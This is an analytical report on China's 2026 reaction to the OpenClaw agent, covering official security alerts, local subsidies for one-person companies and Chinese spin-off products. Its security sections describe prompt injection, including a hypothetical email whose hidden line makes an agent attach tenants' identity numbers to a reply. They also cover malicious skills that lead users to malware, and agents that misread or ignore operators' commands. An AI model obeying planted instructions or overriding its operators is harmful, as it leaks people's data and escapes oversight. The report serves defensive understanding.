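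This is hard to prevent because a language model receives its user's request and the page's contents as the same kind of text. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agents, argues that models cannot reliably tell the two apart, so better-worded standing instructions cannot fully solve the problem. OpenClaw has done poorly in tests. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) cites an audit that scored its robustness to prompt injection at 57%. *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Report* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) cites a harsher test of 47 attacks, in which OpenClaw's built-in defences succeeded 17% of the time.

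An agent can also do damage without an attacker, by misreading its instructions. CNCERT warned that it might delete important emails. The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center, a body under MIIT, warned that an agent in a factory might misunderstand a command and publish confidential production data on the internet.

Malicious skills are the third danger. Ordinary antivirus software is bad at judging them because a skill is mostly plain text. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by the malware-checking service VirusTotal, describes a skill that posed as a finance tool. No antivirus engine flagged the file, because it contained almost no code. The malware was a separate program that the skill's instructions told users to download and run. VirusTotal traced 314 malicious skills to the same account.

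Finally, CNCERT pointed to published vulnerabilities. These matter most on installations open to the internet, which attackers can find by scanning and then test for known flaws. According to the public security ministry's information centre, OpenClaw by default accepted connections from any outside address, required no login, and stored keys and chat records unencrypted. Shanghai Jian Qiao University attributed the open connections to older versions. If that is right, updating would have removed part of the danger.

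### Why the combination is worse

OpenClaw normally has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world, a combination in AI agents that the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta".

Suppose a clerk in a city housing bureau asks the agent to summarise the morning's email and answer the routine messages. One message, apparently from a contractor, contains a hidden line telling the agent to find the list of tenants' identity numbers and attach it to the reply. The agent does so, and the clerk sees only a tidy summary. The agent used permissions the clerk had given it, so nobody needed to steal a password or break into the network. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way of classifying agents, describes this as an "authorization bypass".

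The theft requires all three conditions. An agent that cannot open the folder has nothing to send, and one that reads only the bureau's own documents never reads the contractor's hidden line. An agent that cannot send anything out cannot leak the list, although a planted instruction could still make it delete the list. Security specialists have a similar "Rule of Two", under which an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself. OpenClaw breaks this rule by design, according to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*.

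Two other studies support the view that these dangers share a cause. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw in the Wild*, argue that prompt injection, malicious skills and data theft are all cases of untrusted influence reaching more privileged parts of the system. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from users' complaints in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub reports.

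An update can fix a bug, but a fully updated OpenClaw still reads strangers' emails and has the clerk's permissions. An office therefore has good reason to restrict where an agent runs and what it can access, as well as to require updates.

### Seven weeks of warnings

MIIT issued the first alert on 5 February, about five weeks before Bloomberg reported the notices. Reuters' *China warns of security risks linked to OpenClaw open-source AI agent* (2026) reported that the ministry had found "high security risks" in some installations with default or badly chosen settings.

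CNCERT followed with an alert on the evening of 10 March. It called the default settings "extremely fragile", according to China Daily (2026), and noted that downloads had surged and that the major domestic cloud platforms now offered one-click installation. The dangers had been publicly known since early February, so the main change by March was probably the number of people exposed. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026) dates the alert to 12 March and adds that it applied particularly to sensitive sectors such as finance and energy.

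Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) reports that MIIT's vulnerability database, NVDB, published its "six dos and six don'ts" on 11 March. On 12 March, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center warned industrial firms that an agent on a control-room computer could ignore the operator's legitimate commands and issue wrong ones, which could stop a production line or wreck equipment. Attackers who took over an agent could also use it to explore the company's network. The centre told firms to keep OpenClaw in an isolated zone with no direct link to industrial control networks and, in principle, to deny it system-level permissions.

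On 13 March the public security ministry's centre published the alert with the most statistics. It grouped the risks under design, default settings, vulnerabilities, skills and uncontrollable behaviour.

As Zhou (2026) reported in *Industry body warns of OpenClaw risks in financial sector*, the National Internet Finance Association, which China's central bank backs, issued an alert on 15 March that named OpenClaw. The association's concerns included stolen banking passwords, mistaken transfers, and uncertainty over who is liable when an automated trade goes wrong, according to Du's *China Internet Finance Body Urges Caution on OpenClaw Use in Financial Sector* (2026). Tom's Hardware wrote that the central bank, the People's Bank of China, had added a "separate warning" at its technology conference on 11 March. According to China Daily (2026), however, the bank called there for the "active,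 prudent, safe and orderly" advancement of AI in finance, which is a general policy line and at least half encouragement.

The Ministry of State Security, which handles counter-espionage, published a user safety manual on 17 March. According to MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026), the ministry recommended ordinary precautions, namely minimal permissions, encryption, activity logs and isolated environments. It also warned that hijacked agents could spread misinformation.

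CNCERT and the Cyber Security Association of China issued joint guidelines on 22 March. They advised ordinary users to install OpenClaw on a dedicated device or in a virtual machine or container (walled-off environments within a computer), rather than on an everyday work computer, according to Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers* (2026). Cloud companies were to assess and strengthen the servers they rented out. Around the same time, Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, said agent security would follow the principles of "least privilege, proactive defence and continuous auditing", according to Ji's *China vows stricter AI safeguards as OpenClaw sparks security fears*.

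None of these bodies is reported to have told the general public to stop using OpenClaw.

### What MIIT told organisations to do

MIIT's 11 March advice is the most useful of these documents for interpreting the notices because it deals directly with offices. NVDB wrote it with security companies and agent providers, and the providers were unlikely to help write a ban on their own products.

The MIIT text opens by describing the uses, risks and responses for four settings in which people use OpenClaw (the "lobster"): offices, software development and maintenance, personal assistance, and financial trading. The office entry covers organisations that connect OpenClaw to their management systems to analyse data, handle documents and help with administration and finance. The main risks there are harmful plugins and skills, an attack that spreads through the internal network, and a lack of records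 for auditors.

Organisations are advised to put the agent on a separate network segment, away from critical systems, test it before deployment, give it the fewest permissions it needs and keep complete logs. They are also advised to forbid the use of "unapproved" OpenClaw terminals on internal networks, which is the prohibition closest to the reported notices.

The word "unapproved" implies that an organisation can grant approval in some cases. An IT department can adopt the prohibition as a rule, and it is nearly identical to the approval rule in the milder state-sector notices.

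The recommendations for other settings are similar. Developers should avoid running OpenClaw directly on live systems and should require a person to approve important operations. Traders need human review and an emergency stop in case the agent places orders uncontrollably.

The six pairs of dos and don'ts apply to everyone:

| Do | Don't |
|---|---|
| Install the latest official version | Use third-party mirror copies or old versions |
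| Check whether the installation is visible from the internet | Expose it to the internet |
| Grant only the permissions a task needs, and confirm important actions | Install it from an administrator's account |
| Review a skill's code before installing it | Use skills that ask for a ZIP download, a shell script or a password |
| Use browser protections, and disconnect if something looks suspicious | Visit unknown sites, click strange links or read untrusted documents |
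| Patch regularly and follow security notices | Switch off detailed logs |

The advice on skills fits the malware that VirusTotal had described in February, which also began with a ZIP download. The advice on untrusted documents would remove one of Willison's three conditions, but it is harder to follow because an office agent that cannot read incoming mail is much less useful.

Under the last pair, MIIT says that "Party and government bodies", enterprises, public institutions and individual users can protect themselves with security tools and antivirus software. This suggests that the ministry did not regard the software as forbidden throughout government, since it would then have had no reason to list government bodies among the users. But the wording may be a stock phrase, so it is limited evidence.

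### How good are the numbers?

Officials and journalists supported these warnings with several statistics. The public security ministry's centre published the most important ones without explaining its methods. Security companies had produced others, including Snyk (2026), which sells tools for finding software flaws and scanned 3,984 skills in early February.

| Subject | Public security centre, 13 March | Other counts |
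|---|---|---|
| Active installations | Over 200,000 worldwide, about 23,000 in China | 135,000 exposed worldwide, cited by Chen and colleagues; over 340,000 exposed, cited by Shanghai Jian Qiao University |
| Share exposed to the internet | 85% | No comparable figure |
| Disclosed vulnerabilities | 258, including 82 recent ones | 91 by 18 March, according to Chen and colleagues |
| Malicious skills | 336 of 3,016 | 76 confirmed among 3,984, according to Snyk |

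The centre counted installations as "internet assets", meaning systems visible online. Such a count would normally miss a copy on a laptop behind an office firewall, so 23,000 is a poor estimate of the number of Chinese users. It is also unclear what the 85% is a percentage of. The estimates of exposed machines were all large but differ by a factor of two and a half, probably because the scans took place at different times and used different definitions.

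The centre rated 12 of the 82 recent vulnerabilities as critical and 21 as high-risk, and described most of the 82 as easy to exploit. Its total of 258 is higher than the 91 in Chen and colleagues' report, possibly because the report counted only flaws in the standard international list. Neither total measures danger very well. More researchers look for bugs in popular software, so they find more, and a bug harms only users who haven't installed the fix.

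The figures on skills have a bigger problem, because they are inconsistent and the centre very likely took at least part of its data from two companies, VirusTotal and Snyk. The centre said that 10.8% of skills were malicious, but 336 out of 3,016 is 11.1%. The total of 3,016 matches VirusTotal's report on 2 February that it had analysed "more than 3,016" skills. The centre also said that 17.7% of skills fetched untrusted outside content and that 2.9% fetched instructions from elsewhere to run. Snyk had published both percentages on 5 February.

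If so, the figures were nearly six weeks old, and an alert about "one skill in ten" may well have been out of date when people read it. The market was growing extremely fast. Chen and colleagues' data, collected up to 18 March, covered 21,420 different skills, about seven times as many. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that ClawHub had also begun to screen skills after the February findings, although the team still found five malicious skills that had got past the screening between February and May.

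Snyk's best-known figure is that 13.4% of skills, or 534, had at least one critical problem. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. An automated scanner combining fixed rules with language models looked for prompt injection, malicious code and suspicious downloads, and any hit counted as critical. The team then checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious, slightly under 2% of the total.

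The 13% is therefore the share of skills that a scanner flagged as dangerous, and the 2% is a minimum for the share that really were. Snyk reported no false alarms on 100 popular, legitimate skills, but this was an easy test because popular skills tend to be better made than the many obscure ones in a marketplace. Snyk's figure for the share of ClawHub skills containing exposed passwords or keys fell from 10.9% in the first version of its findings to 0.7% in the fuller account.

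Scanners also disagree with one another. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites an analysis of 67,453 skill submissions with three scanners. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged as malicious, over 80% were flagged by only one and 0.69% by all three.

Counts that trace malicious skills to the attackers are more reliable in one respect, because they do not depend only on a scanner's classification of each file. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) reports that the company Koi Security identified 341 malicious skills in one campaign. The Chinese security company Antiy extended that work and by 5 February had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). A few people could therefore produce most of the malicious skills, and the percentage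 of skills that were malicious could change sharply within days as they uploaded more or ClawHub deleted them.

The exact share hardly matters for an office, because even 2% is too high for a ministry with thousands of employees to let each of them choose skills alone. The numbers justify controls on installation, but they are too weak to show that the danger was rising in March or was greater in China than elsewhere.

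### Risks particular to the Chinese state

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore gave a similar warning in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026). China has additional reasons for concern, which depend on where the data goes and how its leaders think about data.

If a bank employee connected OpenClaw to a foreign company's language model and used it to process customer files, those files would be sent abroad even without an attack or malfunction. Anthropic and OpenAI reduced this risk by not officially offering their models in mainland China, but determined users can still reach them through intermediaries.

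That could also be illegal. The Data Security Law of 2021 protects "important data" and sets stricter rules for "core data", which includes information affecting national security and the lifelines of the economy. With some exceptions, operators of critical infrastructure must pass a CAC security assessment before they send personal information or important data out of the country. The central bank has applied the data laws to finance in detailed rules in force since 30 June 2025, as Clifford Chance's *The People's Bank of China Data and Cyber Security Measures* (2025) explains. These laws were written for deliberate transfers, such as a company moving its records to a foreign server, but an agent can transfer data every time it answers a question.

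Xi has treated data as a matter of national security for years. His "holistic" concept of national security, announced in 2014, extends the term beyond defence to the economy, technology and society, and the Data Security Law requires officials to follow it. In 2022 Xi chaired a meeting that described the basic rules for data as important to both national development and national security. The same year the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan for data violations, after a review it had opened on national security grounds. Officials who remembered that case would not want to be responsible for an employee's agent uploading a ministry's files.

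Yet this concern is almost absent from the public alerts. Those from MIIT, the industrial security centre and the public security centre do not name any foreign model provider or mention data export. MIIT even told users to get the software from official channels, avoid third-party copies and follow OpenClaw's own security announcements, which suggests that the program's foreign origin was not the main worry.

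The finance association came closest. According to Du, it warned that credit records, loan documents and transaction histories may pass to "third parties" when an agent connects to a language model. A Chinese model company is also a third party, so switching to DeepSeek would keep the records in China but still send them outside the bank.

This silence is suggestive but not conclusive. Officials write public alerts for everyone, including home users, and might well leave out reasons that they would include in a confidential notice to a ministry.

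### Which risks explain which measures

The general risks are enough to explain the public alerts, which consist almost entirely of advice on settings, permissions, skills and updates. They also explain most of the reported notices. The approval rule for office devices matches MIIT's public recommendation. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) also describes the condition about personal phones on a company's network, which makes sense if an attack can spread from one device to the rest of the network. An IT department needs to know which copies are already installed before it can patch them or close their connections to the internet.

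Security risks are a less obvious explanation for outright bans, since MIIT had described how to run the software with reasonable safety. The sensitivity of state data may have been the deciding reason to ban it for some employees. But an office with no one able to set up an isolated machine might also have chosen a ban because it was simple, so a ban alone is not evidence of a national security motive.

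Only the state's own security concerns can explain the reported ban on military families using OpenClaw. A relative's phone at home isn't connected to an office network, but it may contain messages, photographs and locations that would interest a foreign intelligence service. The ban is the clearest sign of a national security motive in the episode, but the report of it relies on one anonymous source.

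It is still unclear whether the notices covered Chinese versions, which would be the best way to tell the two motives apart. But banking professionals told Liao and Chen that their internal networks strictly restricted agent tools "such as OpenClaw", which suggests a rule about agents in general. Meanwhile, some brokerages were trying OpenClaw for organising data, writing reports and researching trading strategies. In finance, at least, an agent's access seems to have mattered more than its origin.

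## Why did local governments subsidise OpenClaw?

At least six local governments proposed paying people to use OpenClaw in the same week that government agencies and state banks were telling staff to keep it off office computers. *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026), an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, lists the six as Longgang district in Shenzhen, the high-tech zones of Wuxi and Hefei, the small city of Changshu, Xiaoshan district in Hangzhou and Qixia district in Nanjing. All six proposals were drafts from governments low in China's administrative hierarchy.

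The local subsidies were not national policy. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* judged that the central authorities had no unified position and were tacitly letting localities experiment. The closest thing to national support came from the state-backed National Supercomputing Internet Platform, which offered each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens over two weeks and cheap tokens afterwards.

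Local governments subsidised OpenClaw mainly because they could add it to an existing policy. Many Chinese cities were already courting one-person companies (OPCs), in which a single founder relies on AI for much of the work, and OpenClaw was a famous new tool that seemed made for such founders.

### Four kinds of support

The packages combined four kinds of support, whose value to a founder varies widely. A cash subsidy usually refunds part of what a company has already spent. In an equity investment, a government-backed fund buys a share of the company, so the founder gives up some ownership and the fund may get its money back. Vouchers and free computing power can be used only for computing. Free office space can help a founder considerably and cost the district little if the building would otherwise stand empty.

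Longgang, where Huawei has its headquarters, published its ten measures on 7 March. Under the district government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施（征求意见稿）*, developers could receive up to 2 million yuan (about $290,000) in cash for contributing key code to international open-source communities, publishing skills for the district's main industries, or connecting OpenClaw to robots and similar devices.

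Companies that bought or built "OpenClaw-type" agents could reclaim up to 40% of the cost through "digital employee" vouchers, also up to 2 million yuan a year, so a company would have to spend at least 5 million yuan to get the full amount. Longgang also offered 30% off a "lobster box", a storage device with the agent ready to run, and subsidies for "lobster service zones" that would install the software free. Installation was an obstacle at the time. City News Service's *Shenzhen District Proposes Policy to Boost OpenClaw and OPC Development* (2026) reported that people were charging 300 yuan to set up OpenClaw remotely and up to 1,500 yuan to do it in person.

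The largest cash subsidies in the draft are capped at 4 million yuan, one for demonstration projects and one for organisations that run OPC communities (shared workplaces with business services). The 10 million yuan in many headlines is equity investment in early-stage OPCs.

Wuxi High-tech Zone followed on 9 March with twelve measures aimed at manufacturing. The largest sum, 5 million yuan, was for breakthroughs in technologies such as robots and automated inspection (Cang, 2026, *Wuxi High-Tech Zone launches supportive policies for OpenClaw project*). Xinhua's digest *多地宣布下场“养龙虾”* (2026) summarises the drafts from Wuxi, Longgang, Changshu and Hefei. Changshu, about an hour from Shanghai, offered thirty days of free office space, lodging and meals, and subsidised high-speed rail tickets so that founders could commute.

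| Draft | Cash | Equity | Computing | Space and housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang | Up to 2 million yuan for code and skills; up to 4 million for demonstration projects | Up to 10 million yuan | Three months free for new OPCs | Two months' free lodging; cheaper offices for up to 18 months |
| Wuxi High-tech Zone | Up to 5 million yuan for key technologies | None reported | Up to 300,000 yuan a year | Up to three years rent-free |
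| Changshu | Up to 3 million yuan for installation platforms | A local AI fund, amount not given | Subsidised, amount not given | Thirty days free, then rent and home-purchase subsidies |
| Hefei High-tech Zone | Part of a total of up to 10 million yuan | Part of the same total | Vouchers, part of the same total | Not reported |

Much less is known about the other two, Qixia and Xiaoshan. GMT8 Press' *Nanjing Qixia District and Jiangning District issue "Raise Crayfish" policy* (2026) reported that Qixia would provide free deployment, free computing power and help with fees for leading Chinese models. It also named neighbouring Jiangning, so Cheng's count of six may be too low. Cheng gives no amounts for Xiaoshan.

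### Checking the totals

Early summaries made the packages look more generous than they were. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, described Longgang's offer as "subsidies and financing of up to 10 million yuan" for companies that build notable OpenClaw applications. This combines the 2 million yuan in cash with the 10 million yuan in equity, which the draft does not reserve for OpenClaw applications. The district's English summary, Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026), separates the two.

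Cheng writes of commitments of up to 20 million yuan per entity, but the highest figure Cheng gives for any single district is 10 million. Two other Shenzhen policies, neither among Cheng's six packages, reach 20 million, and one of them may well be the source of the figure. A draft from Longhua district, published on 10 March, offered that much to projects that build public platforms for the AI agent industry, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026). Longgang district's general AI measures, *深圳市龙岗区关于支持人工智能产业引领高质量发展若干措施（修订稿）*, cover up to half of a company's computing bill, to a maximum of 20 million.

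Under the second policy, Longgang's ordinary computing subsidy for AI companies was five times the largest cash payment in its "lobster" draft for OpenClaw.

### One-person companies came first

Longgang introduces its draft as a way to carry out Shenzhen's action plan for AI one-person companies (OPCs). That plan took effect on 1 January 2026 and sets a target of more than ten OPC communities by the end of 2027, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Action Plan for Building a Pioneer AI OPC Entrepreneurship Ecosystem (2026-2027)* (2026). When the plan took effect, OpenClaw was a little-known project less than six weeks old.

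Other cities had started even earlier. The Lin-gang area of Shanghai launched a scheme offering OPCs free workspace and housing in August 2025, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Zero Cube emerges as a fertile ground for OPC development*. On 12 December, another zone in Wuxi published a three-year OPC plan and Nanjing opened the largest OPC community in Jiangsu province, according to Zhejiang Daily's *“一人公司”成长三角创投新风口* (2026). By January, Wuxi High-tech Zone had its own OPC community.

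Cheng found that neither Beijing nor Shanghai had issued incentives specifically for OpenClaw by late March, and describes both as setting boundaries more than promoting. Shanghai was, however, backing OpenClaw through a developer competition, according to Caixin's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI-Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026). Both cities also subsidised much the same things without naming OpenClaw. By July, four Beijing districts had published or revised OPC policies, with computing subsidies of up to 3 million yuan in Fengtai, according to Beijing News's *北京多区竞发“英雄帖” AI“一人公司”迎来黄金时代* (2026). A draft policy from one of the four, Dongcheng's *东城区关于支持OPC高质量发展的若干措施（征求意见稿）*, offered to refund half the cost of using models or computing power, up to 1 million yuan, for OPCs working with AI tools including agents, so an OPC using OpenClaw could presumably claim it.

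Governments like one-person companies partly because a graduate who founds one is no longer looking for work, which helps in a weak labour market even if the firm stays tiny. Xinhua's *China's "city of the future" builds hub for AI-powered one-person companies* (2026) reported that the central government called for faster growth of AI-powered one-person companies in June and for new forms of AI employment and entrepreneurship in October. Its examples include Xue Yang, a new graduate who founded a technology company in Xiongan, near Beijing, and received an order on her second day of business.

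Such founders may be unusual. The trade website opcquan's *2026中国OPC白皮书* (2026) cites a survey in which the median OPC founder earned less than 7,000 yuan a month, and press visits in March to OPC communities in four cities, where about 30% of desks were empty. It describes the sector's main problem as booming supply and struggling demand. If that is right, a subsidised agent would help founders produce more of what they already found hard to sell. Dongcheng later added an "order pool", through which it passes work to OPCs, which seems better suited to the problem.

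### What an official gains

District leaders had several reasons to subsidise OpenClaw quickly. AI Plus sets ambitious targets for the use of agents, and Baptista reported that both Longgang and Wuxi presented their drafts as part of it. Supporting OpenClaw let them show progress with a product that was widely known that week.

Cities were also competing for the same founders. A founder with a laptop can move from Shanghai to Changshu much more easily than a factory can. Zheng (2026), a reporter for China City News, described serving one-person companies as a key task for cities that want to get ahead in the new field. This competition helps explain why the packages appeared within days of one another and were so similar. A district that waited to see whether agents were useful risked losing founders to one that didn't, and publishing a draft cost almost nothing. In July, Dongcheng cut its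 public consultation to seven days because companies urgently wanted the policy.

Longgang had stronger incentives than most. Its leaders have adopted the slogan "All in AI" and want the district's economy to exceed 800 billion yuan by 2030, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *如何让居民过得更好？* (2026). Since 2024 it has also run a scheme to put new technology into public projects such as schools, clinics and police buildings. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *从“建项目”到“育场景”* (2026) reports that the scheme makes an official's record on innovation an important factor in promotion. The district's science bureau, discipline inspectors and auditors have issued a list of circumstances in which officials will not be blamed for failed experiments.

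These rules cover government construction and IT projects, so they did not apply directly to subsidies for private OpenClaw users. But they show how much personal stakes can differ. A bank manager who approves OpenClaw has little to gain, while an official in Longgang who tries a new technology may be promoted if it works and has some protection if it doesn't. On 20 October the NDRC, China's central planning agency, named the scheme a model case for the rest of the country.

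Cheng sees a bigger change in what local governments compete for, from firms and employees to running agents and the computing power those agents consume. The drafts only partly support this. Longgang's vouchers and computing subsidies reward use, but much of every package whose details are known consists of familiar tools for attracting firms and people: free lodging, cheap offices, settlement grants for graduates and payments to community operators.

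The totals that state media have published since then support the same conclusion, because they count OPC communities. People's Daily Online's *Hangzhou sees rise of AI-driven one-person companies* (2026) cites a national report that the number rose from 95 to 618 in the first half of 2026. Xinhua cited a team led by a Fudan University professor that counted 426 in May. The definitions clearly differ, since the smaller count covers more provinces. Communities are easy to open, and counting them gives little indication of whether anyone inside is running an agent or earning a living.

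### Wuxi's security conditions

The districts knew about the security warnings, and Wuxi's draft included measures to address them. Anyone deploying OpenClaw there would have to obtain certification that it worked with Chinese technology, to reduce supply-chain risk. Cloud platforms offering the software would have to give it the fewest permissions possible, block access to directories of sensitive data and regularly have testers attack the system. The zone also planned to explore setting up a compliance centre to advise companies on sending data abroad.

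Two days later, MIIT also recommended minimal permissions but did not call for domestic certification. So a district eager to attract OpenClaw developers expressed more concern about the software's foreign origin than the central agencies did in their public alerts.

Other local governments treated security unevenly. Changshu offered to support a service to check and certify skills, which would address one of the better-documented dangers. Longgang's ten measures set no security conditions for the software, although the public data it promised developers would exclude personal details.

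Some districts also pay companies for satisfying the national regulator. Longhua proposed up to 5 million yuan for firms whose algorithms enter the CAC's register for deepfakes and similar media, and Wuxi offered 500,000 yuan for industrial models that complete national registration. For a small company, such a reward could exceed the cost of compliance.

### Futian puts an agent to work

Futian, another Shenzhen district, went beyond subsidies and used an agent in its own offices. It launched the agent on the weekend of 7 and 8 March, as agencies elsewhere were receiving the notices against OpenClaw. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) gives the fullest account.

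In 2025, the district had introduced "AI Digital Employees" based on the Chinese model DeepSeek. Version 2.0, nicknamed the "Government Lobster", runs on DinTal Claw, a localised version of OpenClaw from Shenzhen Aquaintelling Technology. Its developer says it can adapt to new uses without repeated development work.

One of the agent's jobs is to check online applications to change health permits. An employee used to spend up to a full working day on the preliminary review. The agent downloads seven types of document, checks them and gives staff an opinion within minutes. China Daily describes this opinion as something for employees to consult, so a person apparently still makes the decision.

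The agent also handles public complaints and requests. Employees used to take up to a month to group the accumulated work orders by subject and trace the causes of recurring problems. Now one command starts the analysis, and the agent suggests improvements after comparing how other large cities deal with similar problems. Li Xiaoming, a data management official in Futian, said the main purpose was to free front-line staff from "long, tedious tasks".

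Xiao Yanghua, the company's chief scientist and a professor at Fudan University, said the system ran on the government's external network and used its existing cloud security. Chinese government bodies generally keep confidential work on a separate internal network and use the external one for routine administration and public services. Futian therefore kept the agent away from the most sensitive systems but not from personal information, since permit applications and complaints contain a lot of it. Strangers submit these documents, so prompt injection is also possible. China Daily gives no details on what the agent could change or send out.

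The claims about DinTal Claw's performance come from the district and its supplier, and include no figures on errors. It is also unclear how much of OpenClaw the product contains. Xiao said DinTal Claw's core architecture had been public since mid-January, when OpenClaw had only begun to attract attention, so the company may have built much of it independently.

China Daily still published this enthusiastic report on 13 March, two days after Bloomberg revealed the notices, and Shenzhen's official website carried it. Xiao told the paper that government departments around the country were asking about the product. Officials in Shenzhen evidently didn't think the warnings ruled out an agent the government itself had commissioned.

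### What became of the drafts

Longgang's consultation closed on 6 April, and it is unclear whether the district ever adopted the package. The same is true of the other five. A district can let a draft lapse without an announcement or move its contents into another policy, and there are signs that Longgang moved some of them. Luo (2026) reported in *龙岗启动免费OPC创业培训 有意者可登录“技能广东”官网报名* that the district offered a free seven-day course in June for 40 would-be OPC founders. Participants who then started a company in Longgang could have two months' free lodging, the same period as in the draft. But they learned to build agents on Coze, a platform from the Chinese company ByteDance, and the report does not mention OpenClaw.

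The policies known to have passed mostly concern one-person companies (OPCs) in general. Guangdong issued a provincial action plan for AI OPCs on 16 March, according to *18 measures to boost OPC!* (2026), and Jiangsu, the province that includes Wuxi, Changshu and Nanjing, followed in July. Shenzhen gave OPCs a firmer legal footing through its revised regulations on small businesses, in force since 1 November. These commit the city to supporting AI OPC communities with computing power, data and help finding investors, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *力挺人工智能“一人公司”社区发展！* (2026).

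At least one place kept OpenClaw's name in its policy. Qianhai, a special economic zone in Shenzhen, offers its OPC teams a free trial of up to three months on an AI platform that includes OpenClaw deployment. The Qianhai authority's undated *前海OPC社区配套支持措施* also promises them access to the international internet, most of which China's censorship system restricts or slows.

Dropping OpenClaw's name made sense whatever Beijing thought of it, because Longgang intended its measures to last three years, a long time to tie public money to one program, and the craze had faded by September. Some officials now also sound cautious about one-person companies (OPCs). When Zhejiang province announced pilots in four cities in October, an official said in Zhejiang Daily's *“一人公司”如何蔚然成林* (2026) that OPCs were still new and that it remained to be seen how far they could go.

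It is not known how much, if anything, the districts paid out under the OpenClaw drafts. The total was probably far less than the headline figures suggest, because those "up to" figures are maximums for a single recipient and each district's budget limits its total spending. When companies asked the Longgang district government to raise the caps in a separate AI fund, it refused, saying that total spending was fixed and that the subsidies were meant to encourage a first trial, not to cover most of the cost.

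In September, for example, Zhengzhou's airport economic zone issued an OPC package offering each company up to 20,000 yuan a month for computing and models, according to Henan Daily's *七项举措、诚意满满，郑州航空港为OPC送上“大礼包”* (2026). The whole computing fund is 10 million yuan a year, which would support about 41 companies at the full rate for a year.

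## What did companies and users do, and did the restrictions slow them?

Chinese technology companies kept releasing their own versions of OpenClaw while state offices were restricting the original. On 11 March, the day Bloomberg reported the state-sector notices, people queued with their laptops at Baidu's headquarters in Beijing to get the software. A day later, SenseTime connected its office assistant to OpenClaw. Six months later, the craze was over and Tencent was closing QClaw, its OpenClaw tool for ordinary users. The restrictions may have contributed to the decline, but the software's cost, its unreliability and the arrival of better products are more convincing explanations.

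### A version from almost everyone

MiniMax was early, releasing MaxClaw in late February. Tencent told The Paper that QClaw followed in early March (*腾讯回应AI助手QClaw将停运*, 2026). Two other Tencent teams released rival products that month, WorkBuddy for offices and Marvis for deeper control of the computer. All three Tencent products were based on OpenClaw, according to *腾讯QClaw将停运，轰轰烈烈的全民养虾运动画上句号* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng.

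Gordon (2026) reported in Fortune that by mid-March every big Chinese cloud provider, including the cloud business of the online retailer JD.com, had embraced OpenClaw or a spin-off. Caixin Global (2026) described other agents from the phone makers Xiaomi, Honor and Huawei.

| Company | Product | Release | Main attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | MaxClaw | Late February | Comes from a company with its own models |
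| Tencent | QClaw | Early March | One-click installation, with orders sent through WeChat |
| Tencent | WorkBuddy | March | Links to Tencent's office software |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi Claw | By mid-March | Runs entirely in Moonshot's cloud |
| ByteDance | ArkClaw | March | Cloud service, with a version for companies |
| Alibaba | JVS Claw | By 20 March | Phone app for people who can't program |
| Alibaba | Wukong | March | Connects several agents for business tasks |
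| Baidu | DuMate | 22 March | Company version with a sandbox and permission controls |
| Tencent | ClawPro | 2 April | Company version with limits on token use |

Companies sold several of these products as protection against the dangers officials were describing. Baidu's DuMate came out on the same day as CNCERT's safety guidelines and offered much of what MIIT had recommended, according to the technology news site DoNews. Other companies ran the agent in their own cloud, where it could not delete files from a user's laptop. The warnings gave companies a reason to sell something safer than the original, though a cloud version also sends the customer's data to the company.

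Tencent's products still depended on the foreign project. WeChat ClawBot, a plugin for commanding an agent from inside the messaging app, stopped working on 24 March because an OpenClaw update had changed how plugins worked. The failure was short and had no security consequences, but it shows that an open licence doesn't protect a Chinese company from a careless change by the original developers.

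### Free software, expensive tokens

OpenClaw is free to download, but someone has to pay for the tokens that its language model processes, and the agent resends all the instructions and accumulated results at every step. If a 40-step task starts with 10,000 tokens and each step adds 500, the model processes 400,000 tokens from resending the original 10,000 and another 390,000 from resending the accumulated results. That makes 790,000 tokens, while an answer from a chatbot might need a few thousand.

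Those numbers are illustrative, but the real ones are of a similar size. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that an agent uses hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens per task, compared with thousands for a chat. It also says agents use five to thirty times as many tokens, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. An agent that checks a mailbox every half-hour makes 48 rounds of requests a day, whether or not any mail arrives.

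A model company can charge for all these tokens, and a cloud company can rent out the server the agent runs on, so it made sense for Tencent's cloud engineers to install free software for strangers. ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, summarises an argument from the trade site EEFocus that the new demand for tokens offered MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu an escape from the high cost of attracting consumers. Moonshot had a further advantage because its Kimi K2.5 became OpenClaw's default free model, according to China Innovation Watch (2026).

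OpenClaw arrived after Chinese companies had spent months cutting prices to win users, and Catherine Thorbecke argued in a Taipei Times column that it gave them a reason to charge more. China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) lists cheap access to models and competition between cloud companies among the causes of the boom.

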